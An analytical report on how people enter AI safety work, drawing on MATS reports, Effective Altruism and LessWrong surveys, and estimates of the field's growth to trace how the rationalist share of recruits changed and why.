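That is why a trusted mentor's reference can count for more than a publication. But some employers told Teichman that three months was still too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let employers assess four or five times as many people.

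*Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a 2024 MATS report based on 31 interviews, reported that the big labs already wanted experienced machine-learning researchers to get through a backlog of experiments. By late 2025, employers still wanted people who could run experiments quickly, but they expected AI to take over much of that work. They thought that within two to five years they would need fewer junior staff for technical tasks and more people who could decide which questions were worth studying.

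AI agents could by then build entire software features alone, and senior engineers got more out of them than junior ones. An experienced engineer notices when the code is badly designed and tells the agent how to fix it. A junior engineer is more likely to accept the code, which someone else may have to rewrite later. The tools therefore raise the standard newcomers have to meet and take over the simple tasks they used to learn from. The forecast could still be wrong if AI also becomes better than most people at choosing experiments, because good research judgement may then not protect senior jobs for long.

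Teichman reported his impressions from the interviews without counting answers, and MATS has not checked how well its 2024 findings held up. But MATS trains mostly junior researchers, so it has little reason to exaggerate a shortage of senior ones, which makes the main finding more believable.

The lab fellowships solve only part of this problem. Companies also need engineers who can add safety measures to their products without making the models worse at other tasks. They usually fill those jobs from their own engineering staff, who know the company's code. Anthropic's fellows mostly use open models and public APIs, and OpenAI's have no internal access, so both groups get little practice at this work and are better prepared for research jobs.

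The shortage also affects how much each new fellow adds to the field. Thomas-Walters argues that a placement makes the field bigger only if the person would not have entered it otherwise and nobody equally good would have taken the job. The second condition is hard to meet when hundreds of able juniors compete for the same posts. A fellowship that produces one good supervisor could do more for the field than one that places several juniors, because the supervisor allows the field to take on more people. Some fellows become supervisors. Nina Panickssery, who trained at MATS in 2023, was on Anthropic's list of possible mentors for 2026.

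Extreme selectivity may also deprive the field of some of those future supervisors. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior safety researchers and rated them again later. The average rating barely moved, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of ten. The two who did best had started as "somewhat above average" and "below average". A programme that accepts one person in thirty could easily have rejected both.

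### Bengio's call to leave the labs

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked people who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies that this route leads to. Bengio (2026) addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He accepted that staff had real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model.

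Bengio's letter followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that important staff who remained at the company publicly shared the view that AI companies might be racing towards catastrophe. Bengio was also recruiting. He runs LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. He wrote, "What we and others like us lack is time, and people like you."

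The letter matters most for Anthropic's fellowship, because more than a third of past fellows joined the company. It would matter less for the other programmes if Clay is right that most alumni in safety jobs work for nonprofits. A fellow can train at a lab and leave afterwards, because the research is meant for publication and mostly uses tools available outside the lab.

If experienced staff leave the labs for outside organisations, the labs' fellows lose mentors and those organisations gain supervisors they need. Joe Benton was on the same list of possible Anthropic mentors as Panickssery, but left the company's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, which independently assesses the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) described former colleagues who felt trapped. They feared that less conscientious people would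 replace them if they left, and that they might contribute to enormous harm if they stayed.

Whether a fellow should accept a lab job depends partly on who would take it instead. Refusing does little harm to the lab's safety work if the next candidate is just as capable and careful, and it gives another organisation a researcher. But if the next candidate is much worse, refusing could make the models less safe without slowing their development. Joe Carlsmith, who had spent years studying AI risk at Open Philanthropy, chose to join Anthropic. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he would help design the character of the company's models. Most placement figures would count both his move and Benton's as jobs in AI safety, although Bengio's argument supports only Benton's.

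## How the rationalist share of recruits changed, 2014 to 2026

No survey appears to have followed a representative sample of AI safety recruits over time. A proper survey would ask everyone who took their first job in the field that year where they first encountered the idea that advanced AI could be dangerous, and would be repeated annually. Researchers have instead surveyed neighbouring groups or asked recruits about something else.

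Only the Effective Altruism Survey has included much the same question for long enough to show a clear trend in where newcomers come from. The question is how members of the EA movement first heard of EA. LessWrong's community survey covers how readers found the site, and MATS knows how its applicants heard of it. A technology company surveyed alignment researchers in 2024, but mainly about their personalities and opinions.

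### Ten years of the Effective Altruism Survey

The EA Survey began in 2014, and people in the movement volunteer to fill it in. Respondents choose one place where they first heard of EA, then tick everything that was important in getting them involved. In 2024 they ticked 3.7 items on average, so the percentages for the second question add up to far more than 100%.

| Question | Route | 2014 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
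|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First heard of EA | LessWrong | 39.1% | 9.6% | — | — | Roughly 6–7% |
| First heard of EA | 80,000 Hours | 3–5% | 9.6% | 12.8% | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| First heard of EA | Local or university EA group | About 3% (2015) | — | — | — | About 8% |
| First heard of EA | Personal contact | About 15% | 14% | 16.3% | 22.6% | 17.9% |
| Important for getting involved | LessWrong | 44.1% | About 20% | About 20% | About 20% | About 20% |
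| Important for getting involved | 80,000 Hours | About 20% | 47.8% | 50.7% | 58.0% | 59.2% |
| Important for getting involved | EA group | About 10% | — | — | 36.8% | 30.6% |

LessWrong was the largest single source in 2014. Mulcahy, Barnett and Hurford still found it second among all respondents to the 2017 survey, but it had dropped out of the top five sources by 2016. In Moss's *EA Survey 2019*, it was level with 80,000 Hours. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 80,000 Hours was second only to personal contacts. In 2024, 7.7% of men and 3.6% of women named LessWrong, which is the basis for the table's estimate of 6 or 7%.

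LessWrong declined much less as a reason for getting involved in EA than as the place where people first heard of it. The share of people who credited LessWrong with helping to get them involved fell by more than half between 2014 and 2017, then stayed at about a fifth for the next seven years. By 2024, this group was roughly three times as large as the group who had first heard of EA there. Many of them must have heard of EA somewhere else and then read the site, so counting only first exposures would greatly understate the importance that readers attribute to LessWrong.

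80,000 Hours gained the most on both questions. Among the newest members in the 2024 survey, 24.6% had first heard of EA through it. Student and local groups also grew. Only about 8% of respondents first heard of EA from a group, but nearly a third said a group had helped get them involved.

The starting figure for LessWrong is somewhat uncertain. In the original report on the 2014 survey, 255 of the 813 self-described effective altruists (31%) came from LessWrong. The 39.1% comes from a later analysis that standardised the answer categories so that the years could be compared. Even from 31%, a fall to 6 or 7% is very large.

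### Astral Codex Ten

Some readers who would once have arrived through LessWrong may instead have come through another rationalist-adjacent site, Astral Codex Ten (called Slate Star Codex until 2021). Its author, Scott Alexander, used to write on LessWrong. In the 2018 EA Survey, the share of newcomers from LessWrong began to fall around 2015, at about the same time as the share from Alexander's blog began to rise. The survey team suggested that the blog might be recruiting from a "rationalist diaspora".

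The share of survey respondents who first heard of EA through the blog Astral Codex Ten rose from 4.4% in 2022 to 8.4% in 2024. But 14.6% of the 2024 respondents found the survey through a link on the blog, and these readers are much more likely than other people to have discovered EA there. Excluding them, the 2024 share falls to 4.6%, and the share who said the blog was important in getting them involved falls from 25.4% to 16.8%.

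The 4.6% can't fairly be compared with the 4.4% from 2022, because the 2022 figure includes everyone, whichever link they followed. The correction may also go too far, because someone who discovered EA through the blog in 2016 and still reads it is quite likely to have found the survey there too. The blog's true share in 2024 was probably between the corrected and uncorrected figures, and it is unclear whether it had grown since 2022.

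Rationalist writing declined sharply after 2014 as the way people first heard of EA, but less than the figures for LessWrong alone suggest. About 15% of the 2024 respondents first heard of EA through LessWrong or Astral Codex Ten, or roughly 11% with the corrected figure for the blog. The total should also include five people who said they discovered EA through a book and named Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, which some of those who chose LessWrong also mentioned.

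### Problems with comparing the years

Every large website that advertises the survey brings in its own readers. In 2024, 80,000 Hours referred 18.5% of respondents, more than Astral Codex Ten did. Excluding those respondents cuts 80,000 Hours' share of first exposures from 15.8% to 11.5%, and the share who called it important from 59.2% to 53.2%. This effect is too small to explain the growth of 80,000 Hours since 2014. A similar correction for 2014 might lower LessWrong's starting figure, if many of that year's respondents found the survey there.

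The survey's answer options have also changed. The survey team merged "friend" into "personal contact", removed some organisations and added podcasts, which accounted for 15.2% of the people who joined in 2020. When the EA Forum became an option in 2024, fewer people ticked "the online EA community", presumably because many had previously ticked it to mean the Forum. Around 2017, Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give away part of their income, converted its local chapters into EA groups, so part of the growth in EA groups may be the same people meeting under another name.

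Each survey covers everyone in the movement at the time, including people who joined ten years earlier, so the totals respond slowly to changes in recruitment. Moss reported that 80,000 Hours was the first source for 9.6% of all respondents in 2019 but for 17% of those who had joined in the previous two years. Recent joiners alone give a more current picture, but comparing them with older groups is difficult because some people in those groups have since left.

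Surveys can misrepresent how many people each route recruited in a given year because they miss those who have since left. Suppose that LessWrong and a careers website each recruited 100 people in 2015, and that 60 of the LessWrong recruits and 30 of the website's had left the movement by 2024. A survey that year could find at most 40 of the LessWrong recruits and 70 of the website's, so the website would look nearly twice as successful in 2015. Sleegers and Moss (2023) warn about this kind of dropout in *EA Survey 2022* when they compare people who joined in different years. The surveys can't show which route loses more people.

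In the 2018 survey, EA Forum members, who tend to be more involved, were more likely than other respondents to have come through LessWrong and less likely to have come through 80,000 Hours. This suggested that LessWrong recruits had stayed and become active. But Rethink Priorities pointed out that the comparison is unfair to routes that had grown recently. LessWrong recruits had joined earlier on average and so had more time to become involved.

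Faulty memory is a smaller problem. In the 2018 data, six of about 2,500 people said they had first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours in 2009 or 2010, before it existed. That is too few to affect the trend, though there is no way to identify respondents who wrongly gave a year when 80,000 Hours did exist.

### Effective altruists are not AI safety recruits

The EA Survey's main weakness for this purpose is that it covers the wrong population. A person who gives to malaria charities and never thinks about AI counts as much as a researcher at Anthropic. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reported in 2024 that a sample of about 250 effective altruists considered global health and animal welfare more promising causes than AI risk. None of them worked on technical alignment, which biases the result away from AI risk, but the result still shows that much of the movement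 lies outside AI safety.

The EA Survey also misses people who went straight from LessWrong to AI safety. In LessWrong's 2023 survey, 37% of respondents said they were not effective altruists, and another 35% said only "sorta". Any of them who read about AI on the site, learned to run experiments and took a job at a lab would probably not appear in the EA Survey.

Some direct evidence suggests that the EA Survey understates the rationalist contribution to work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy compared its 2020 survey of people with promising careers in longtermism with that year's EA Survey, and found that a somewhat larger percentage of its own respondents had come from LessWrong and from Yudkowsky's novel. However, most of them had first encountered the ideas by about 2015, when LessWrong was more important to everyone, so that timing may explain some of the difference.

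The EA Survey is also biased in the other direction because, like Open Philanthropy's survey, it misses machine-learning researchers with no connection to either community. If these researchers have become more common, the rationalist share of AI safety recruits has fallen further than any survey of effective altruists could show.

People also change their minds about causes after joining EA. In earlier EA Surveys, about 60% of longtermists said they had once put a different cause first. Someone who found EA through GiveWell in 2013 and switched to AI safety in 2019 would count as a GiveWell recruit, even if LessWrong or a friend persuaded them to switch.

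The EA Survey trend is good evidence that LessWrong became a much less important route into effective altruism, which was one of the main routes into AI safety. It is weaker evidence about AI safety itself, because people also enter the field without going through EA, and nobody has measured how many do.

### How applicants heard about MATS

The most direct evidence from an AI safety programme emerged during an argument. In December 2024, John Wentworth, a theorist and early MATS mentor, wrote that most people in the past few years had first come into alignment through EA student clubs. He described these students as fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates from fairly typical universities, and worried about the kind of researcher this produced.

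Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that this seemed quite wrong, at least from what MATS could see. In its most recent application round, the largest sources of applicants were, in order:

1. personal recommendations
2. posts on X
3. the AI Safety Fundamentals courses
4. LessWrong
5. 80,000 Hours
6. AI safety student groups

Kidd added that only about 20% of fellows in the last four or so programmes had been undergraduates. About half of those accepted tended to be students of any kind, Kidd said, and the rest were working professionals. MATS similarly counted 48% of fellows in its winter 2023–24 cohort as students.

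LessWrong was still ahead of 80,000 Hours, although 80,000 Hours was ahead in the EA Survey. This may be because MATS recruits people who already know about AI safety, and many of them read LessWrong whether or not they first learned about the field there. MATS also publishes many of its announcements and results on LessWrong.

Kidd ranked the sources but gave no percentages. If each applicant named one source, LessWrong, which ranked fourth, supplied at most a quarter of applicants, since three other sources each supplied at least as many. Its share could have been 20% or 5%. Showing a trend would also require comparable rankings from several years.

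Kidd and Wentworth were partly talking about different stages of entry. Wentworth was describing what first draws people towards alignment, while the MATS figures show how applicants heard of one programme, often years later. Clara, the invented recruit who joined a university EA group in 2017 and won a fellowship in 2021, could truthfully have told the fellowship that she found it through a post on X. Many of the graduate students and professionals at MATS may once have belonged to a student club. Kidd's answer shows that most MATS fellows don't arrive directly from undergraduate clubs, but Wentworth could still be right about where they began.

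The same problem affects LessWrong's place in the ranking. An applicant who read the Sequences in 2014 and heard about MATS from a colleague in 2024 would be counted under personal recommendations. So would someone who had never visited LessWrong but heard about MATS from a rationalist friend. The second applicant came through a rationalist channel, but the ranking doesn't show this.

A participant in MATS's summer 2025 programme polled the fellows about Yudkowsky's new book on the dangers of AI, and a significant minority had ordered it before publication. This gives a small hint about how much contact fellows have with rationalist writing, but they could easily have picked up their interest in Yudkowsky's argument at MATS.

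### The alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed

AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, came much closer to surveying the right people. About 125 alignment researchers with current grant funding replied, and AE Studio gave $40 to charity for each eligible reply. The respondents included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and MATS, and 18% said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation.

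AE Studio's survey results cover participants' personality, moral values, politics and views about research, but not how they entered the field. Even if the survey had asked, its sample would have overstated the rationalist share by an unknown amount. AE Studio found nearly all its participants by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so researchers who had never read either site had little chance of seeing the invitation.

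The survey is more useful as evidence of how readers of these forums had changed by 2024. On average, they thought evaluations and interpretability were the most promising areas of alignment research, and theoretical approaches among the least promising. More than half of the researchers were under 30, and only about 40% had spent two or more years in the field. A new researcher who read LessWrong in 2024 was therefore quite likely to want to run experiments on models. Many experimenters read the same forum as the theorists, so counting theorists would be a poor way to estimate how many people came through rationalist channels.

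In their written answers, many respondents also distinguished alignment researchers from the "typical EA/rationalist types", describing them as more technical and more practical. This would fit a field developing its own identity. But people asked how their group differs from another will usually name some difference, and AE Studio used a language model to summarise these answers.

### How fast the field grew

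The falling share is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the field. In 2022, about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 100 on other safety work, such as governance and advocacy. By September 2025, about 600 worked on technical safety and 500 on other safety work, raising the total from about 400 to 1,100. These estimates come from listing known organisations and guessing how many full-time staff at each work on safety.

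The numbers are rough. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence noted that the list counted 25 of the Centre's staff, though perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks from very advanced AI. An academic thought the total was much too low because it left out researchers in university departments and companies that don't describe themselves as safety organisations. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The finding that the field more than doubled in three years still holds, as long as both counts left out the same kinds of people.

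More than half of the growth was outside technical research. The largest non-technical employer on the list is the European Union's AI Office, which opened in 2024 and has an estimated 50 people working on safety. Lawyers and civil servants there are unlikely to have come through either LessWrong or a machine-learning bootcamp. They lower the rationalist share of the field as much as the same number of engineers would, even if none of them came through a machine-learning route. Technical staff, whose numbers roughly doubled, are a better measure of whether machine-learning routes outgrew rationalist ones.

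Growth in staff totals also understates recruitment. A field that grows from 400 to 1,100 people must have recruited more than 700, because some of the original 400 will have left. If many left, newcomers could be a large majority of the field by 2025, and any survey of current staff would mostly reflect the routes they took.

### Share and count

Growth on this scale would reduce LessWrong's share of recruits even if the site brought in as many people as before. For example, if it supplied 40 of the field's 100 recruits in an early year and 40 of 500 in a later year, its share would fall from 40% to 8%.

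| | Recruits through LessWrong | All recruits | LessWrong's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early year | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Later year, if LessWrong recruits half as many | 20 | 500 | 4% |
| Later year, if it recruits the same number | 40 | 500 | 8% |
| Later year, if it recruits twice as many | 80 | 500 | 16% |

The share falls steeply in all three later cases, including the one where LessWrong has doubled its recruits. Because the total grew fivefold, the number of rationalist recruits falls only if their share drops below 8%, a fifth of its old level.

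The same calculation works with real totals. The field grew from about 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. No one knows what share of the 2022 workforce had come through rationalist channels, but if it was 40%, to pick a number for illustration, that would be 160 people. Those 160 would make up about 15% of the field in 2025, so the rationalist share could have dropped from 40% to 15% in three years without any fall in the number of rationalist recruits in the field.

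MATS has grown even faster, from 429 applicants for winter 2023–24 to about 2,200 for summer 2026. If LessWrong had brought in a fifth of the earlier applicants, about 86 people, the same number would be only 4% of the later ones.

In the EA Survey, LessWrong's share of first exposures to EA fell to about a sixth of its 2014 level. A similar fall among technical safety staff would not necessarily mean that fewer of them came from LessWrong. The number of technical staff has grown by about 21% a year since 2010, which would multiply it by eight between 2014 and 2025. If LessWrong's share had fallen to a sixth over that period, the number who came from LessWrong would have risen by about a third.

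The share of EA Survey respondents who had first heard of EA through GiveWell had fallen by 2022, according to Sleegers and Moss, but their number was similar from one survey to the next. Giving What We Can's share also fell, but the number of people was lower than at its peak too. Raw numbers are also hard to compare across years, because just over 2,000 people took the survey in 2020 and more than 3,500 did in 2022.

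The best available count suggests that the number of people LessWrong brought in fell, at least for a few years. The 2018 survey team grouped respondents by the year they first heard of EA. Only a little over 200 first heard of it from 2009 to 2012, compared with about 700 in 2017 alone. Almost every source brought in more people over time, but LessWrong and Giving What We Can had each brought in fewer people every year since 2015.

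Totals from different surveys support this. In 2014, 255 respondents had come from LessWrong. In 2019, about 205 had (9.6% of the 2,137 who answered the question), even though the later survey was much bigger and could include everyone from the first one who was still in the movement. Some LessWrong recruits may have left effective altruism by then, or stopped filling in surveys. Still, both ways of counting suggest that LessWrong was sending fewer people into EA by the late 2010s. Neither shows whether it was sending fewer into AI safety, which LessWrong readers could enter without joining EA.

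Changes in the number of people entering the rationalist community itself are harder to track. LessWrong's survey had 3,083 responses in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 558 in 2023. These figures are a poor measure of the site's readership, because turnout depended heavily on who ran the survey and how widely they advertised it. In 2023 the organiser was also testing which places brought in the most responses.

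The 2023 answers show that new people were still arriving. Of the 525 respondents who said how long ago they had found the community, 290 (55%) had found it within the past five years. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, which had ended eight years earlier, was still the largest source of these newer members, at 21.5%. Alexander's blog was second at 18.5%, and effective altruism websites accounted for 6.6%.

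LessWrong therefore still had readers who might go into AI safety. In the whole 2023 sample, 82 people (15.6%) already worked or studied in AI, and when the organiser asked which other communities respondents belonged to, many wrote in AI safety.

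## Why the mix of routes changed

LessWrong's share of newcomers to effective altruism fell steeply between 2014 and 2019, and the number of people it brought in was also dropping by 2018. MATS, ChatGPT and the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund had supported this work, all came later, so they can't have started the fall. They may explain what happened afterwards.

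The newer routes may also have grown for reasons that did not harm the rationalist ones. The table lists the proposed causes with rough dates.

| Proposed cause | When it took hold | Main effect it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work came to need machine-learning skill | Gradually from the mid-2010s | More recruits train in machine learning |
| Labs created paid safety jobs | From about 2016, faster after 2021 | More recruits by machine-learning routes |
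| Funders paid for student groups and training | Mostly after 2020 | More places on newer routes |
| ChatGPT and public warnings spread concern | From November 2022 | More recruits by every route |
| Recruiters left out rationalist material | By about 2022 | Fewer first exposures through rationalist writing |
| Rationalist organisations recruited less | From late 2020 | Fewer recruits through workshops and personal contact |

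### LessWrong before 2018

A simpler explanation for the early fall, which none of these causes explains well, is that LessWrong itself had faded. Lightcone Infrastructure reports that the site's activity on almost every measure grew four to five times between 2017 and 2024, to about twice the original site's peak. This implies that activity in 2017 was half the old peak or less. By then Yudkowsky had finished his novel, and Scott Alexander was writing on his own blog. A less active forum would send fewer people into effective altruism or anything else.

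After 2017 the site recovered, but its share of first exposures to EA kept falling. A commenter on *EA Survey 2022* suggested three reasons for declines like this. The older sites might have become worse at recruiting, new routes might have made each old one relatively less important, or the sites might already have won over the people easiest to persuade. Competition from new routes can explain why the site supplied a smaller share in the later years even though it was busier, but not the falling numbers before 2018.

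Another commenter suspected that LessWrong readers had come to dislike the online spaces where the survey team looks for respondents, most of which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs. If so, the survey increasingly missed these readers, and part of the later fall is a measurement error.

### Machine-learning skill

Modern AI systems are neural networks trained by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors. If the most dangerous systems will come from this method, testing a safety measure requires knowing how to train and examine such networks. This explanation predicts a change in how recruits train and whom employers hire, but not a drop in the number of people who first read about AI risk on LessWrong.

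The best evidence comes from MIRI, which tried the alternative. In 2017 it began a largely unpublished research programme to find a new basis for alignable AI that did not rely on gradient descent. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, and some staff left. Within three years, MATS was recruiting mostly experimenters as mentors.

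By 2023, people in the field were asking for machine-learning recruits. Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, surveyed 19 AI safety experts that year on what kinds of people the field most needed. Information security experts came first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising machine-learning PhD students.

MIRI's failure left the main alternative to gradient descent without a sponsor, but it is weaker evidence against that approach than it looks. Soares did not know whether the project had failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. The failure also didn't prove that experiments on neural networks would make AI safe, and MIRI's leaders were still pessimistic about most of other people's research, including work on ordinary machine learning.

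The need for machine-learning skills explains why recruits trained differently, but it is a poor explanation for any fall in the number from the rationalist community. LessWrong readers could also learn machine learning, or know it already. MIRI's recruits in 2019 included Evan Hubinger, a former OpenAI intern, and Jeremy Schlatter, an engineer who had worked on OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2.

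### Paid jobs at the labs

A lab that advertises a safety job and sets a coding test can hire someone who knows nobody in the field. Such hiring should bring in more recruits through machine-learning routes whenever labs expand, and so lower the rationalist share.

MIRI (2019) reported that it had gained eight research staff in two years and expected a team of 20 by February 2020. It planned to add around ten more by the end of 2021, or about five a year. Anthropic seems to have hired 60 or 70 people from its fellowship alone in under two years. Even if MIRI had met its target and kept growing at that rate, it would have provided only a small share of the field's roughly 600 technical jobs in 2025.

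MIRI also sent people to the newer employers. In its 2024 strategy update, it said its own research jobs had "far more unusual and constrained" requirements, and that it often told researchers and engineers who didn't obviously meet them to apply to Redwood Research. MIRI had also helped set up an office for Redwood and other safety organisations. Someone who first approached MIRI could therefore end up running experiments on language models.

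Labs don't publish where their safety staff first encountered AI risk, which weakens this explanation. Many of the people they hired for their research could have started on LessWrong. Hubinger later moved from MIRI to Anthropic. Also, the jobs existed because deep learning had worked, so their effect is very hard to separate from the effect of the growing need for machine-learning skill.

### Money for groups and training

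Student groups, courses and fellowships need money to offer places, and one commenter on *EA Survey 2022* thought funding was the obvious explanation for the changing mix. The commenter wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent at least $211 million on a programme called Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism), and that 80,000 Hours had spent $2.6 million on marketing in 2022.

The $211 million is plausible as a total. Open Philanthropy later renamed the programme, and by 2025 its *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* reported more than $500 million in over 1,310 grants. But the $211 million is a poor measure of what funders spent on the newer routes into AI safety, because the programme also pays for biosecurity work and appears to have paid for LessWrong.

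The marketing figure explains less of the change. Among people who first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours, the most common answer in the 2022 survey was that they had found it through their own searches for terms such as "ethical careers". Far fewer mentioned advertisements, although Sleegers and Moss noted that some of these searches might have led to paid results.

Individual grants give a better idea of when the balance changed. The table draws partly on Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* and Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*.

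| Recipient | Date and purpose | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | February 2019; two years' support, including workshops and a summer programme | $2.65 million | Open Philanthropy |
| MATS | Third cohort, winter 2022–23 | $1.54 million | Longterm Wiki |
| Lightcone | After September 2022; two years' support, mostly for LessWrong | $2.96 million | Open Philanthropy |
| MATS | May 2024; two cohorts | $2.38 million | Open Philanthropy |
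| FAR.AI | April 2025; field-building | $6.65 million | Good Ventures |
| BlueDot Impact | June 2025; general support | $25.65 million | Good Ventures |

Open Philanthropy was still funding the rationalist organisations when the newer routes began. In 2020, it gave MIRI $4.38 million, nearly three times what it later gave for the third MATS cohort. The largest grants to newer routes came later. BlueDot's 2025 grant was nearly nine times as large as the two years of support Lightcone received. These are single grants, and most of the recipients had other income, so the table doesn't show the total each received.

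There is good evidence that more money created more places. MATS cut its stipend in 2023 to afford more fellows, and it was rejecting most of its applicants, so it could have filled extra places with more funding. But funders spent more partly because AI had advanced faster than many people expected, so those advances would have led to some of the growth that seems to come from grants.

The timing of the spending also limits how much funding can explain. The commenter who cited the $211 million acknowledged that some of it came only in late 2022. By then, LessWrong's share of newcomers to effective altruism had been low for years.

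### ChatGPT, public warnings and FTX

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the following months, millions of people used a capable AI system for the first time, and some of the best-known researchers in the field said publicly that the technology could be dangerous. Anyone could now read the argument in a newspaper. If this explanation is right, interest should have surged from 2023, much of it among people who had no contact with the rationalist community or effective altruism.

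MIRI had been making the argument for 20 years when it described the change in a strategy update. The update singled out the public statements by Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, and cited a one-sentence warning about extinction signed by the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of others. The public and policymakers took the risk more seriously than MIRI had expected. The majority leader opened a US Senate meeting on AI that year by asking everyone present to estimate the chance of a doomsday scenario. People were still coming to the field because of the news three years later, when applications to SPAR surged.

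However, rationalists wrote some of the warnings. In March 2023, *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs, and MIRI reports that it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Lightcone says the article, ChatGPT and an earlier Yudkowsky essay were the main reasons many measures of activity on LessWrong peaked in 2023. The surge in public concern therefore probably led more people to AI safety through LessWrong, at least for a while, even if it brought in many more by other routes.

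In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, Yudkowsky published a very pessimistic post about humanity's chances, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". John Wentworth wrote that he would not be surprised if most people who got into alignment over the next year had done so mainly because of it. Several had told him they hadn't realised how bad the situation looked, or had assumed MIRI was dealing with it.

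He was guessing from occasional conversations with newcomers, and the guess seems to conflict with his 2024 claim that most of the recent recruits had first come through EA student clubs. Both could be true if students joined a club, read the post and then decided to change careers.

More interest doesn't necessarily produce more recruits. A fellowship with 100 places will train 100 people whether 1,000 or 3,000 apply, though it may choose better ones. Public concern could have increased recruitment by encouraging donors, governments and companies to pay for more places and jobs, but this effect is hard to distinguish from that of the funding itself.

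FTX collapsed in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, which makes comparisons of 2022 with 2023 unreliable. Lightcone's head believes the collapse reduced traffic to almost everything near effective altruism, and affected 80,000 Hours and the EA Forum much more than LessWrong. If so, the collapse probably raised the rationalist share relative to EA channels at first.

### Recruiting without rationalist material

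Some recruiters decided that LessWrong was the wrong place to send an AI researcher. Vael Gates, who had found the field through CHAI, talked to AI researchers about safety and emailed them material to read. Gates very rarely included the email's optional section of rationalist material, and only after bringing up the subject in person and getting a positive reaction.

Gates wanted to reach a wider audience, and thought there should be room for people who worked in universities or industry without joining the rationalist community. Those who would enjoy the community could usually find it themselves once they started searching online. Gates acknowledged that field-builders disagreed about this, particularly about whether newcomers should be the kind of people who enjoy LessWrong.

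Another participant in the discussion was troubled that mentioning LessWrong might put researchers off. They thought that if it did, the community should try to change that perception. They also saw a possible advantage, because fewer newcomers might keep the community from becoming "diluted".

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* offers some support for choosing the reading carefully. Machine-learning researchers rated several texts and talks on how much they liked, agreed with and learned from them, and tended to prefer the more technical and less philosophical ones. A series by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, did best, followed by a talk by Gates and an essay by Sam Bowman. Pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith did worst. Both then worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, so the result is more about philosophical writing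 in general than about LessWrong.

The 2023 survey by Justen and colleagues is evidence of a similar wish for distance, but from effective altruism (EA). Most of the experts surveyed agreed that most EA-branded organisations wanting to contribute to AI safety should drop the brand, and most wanted separate EA and AI safety student groups at the top 20 universities. They generally thought contact with EA improved people's safety work, though some worried that EA looked like a cult or sent promising researchers towards abstract or unproductive work.

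The organisers had invited 54 experts, mostly people known to experienced staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and warned that respondents had answered quickly. FTX, whose founder was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, had collapsed the year before, so the experts had a recent reason to want a different name. Their answers don't show what they thought of the rationalist community.

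If many recruiters worked as Gates did, more people would first hear about AI safety elsewhere and read LessWrong later. The EA Survey shows a similar pattern for LessWrong and effective altruism, but that pattern already existed in 2019. Gates's choice may have changed what some researchers read, but there is no evidence that it changed how many entered the field.

### The end of MIRI's workshops

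In 2019, MIRI recruited mainly through AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of workshops it ran with CFAR. Each lasted four or five days, and MIRI paid all expenses. They combined CFAR-style reasoning exercises with discussion of when advanced AI might arrive, what the technical problems were and how people might work on them.

MIRI ran eight AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops in 2019 and planned ten for 2020. Each had roughly 15 participants, so the 2019 workshops offered about 120 places. That was more than any MATS cohort before 2026, though a workshop took days and MATS takes months. MIRI's new staff typically came from AIRCS, and other safety organisations had also hired participants. A separate summer programme served mathematicians.

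The expansion stopped soon afterwards. Early in the pandemic, MIRI moved most of its work to rural areas, and in late 2020 it began to scale back its alignment research. Its theoretical team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to enlarge it. As of 2023, MIRI was not actively planning any more workshops, according to its *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*. That year it turned to policy and the general public, whereas it had aimed most of its earlier outreach at people who might do technical work.

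MIRI stopped recruiting because its leaders had lost confidence in their research and thought the whole field was moving too slowly to prevent a disaster, so hiring ten more researchers no longer made much sense. Lack of money wasn't the reason. MIRI had raised about $6.4 million in 2020, and its yearly spending fell from $7.7 million that year to $5.4 million in 2022. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves, without having held a formal fundraiser since 2019 (MIRI, 2024).

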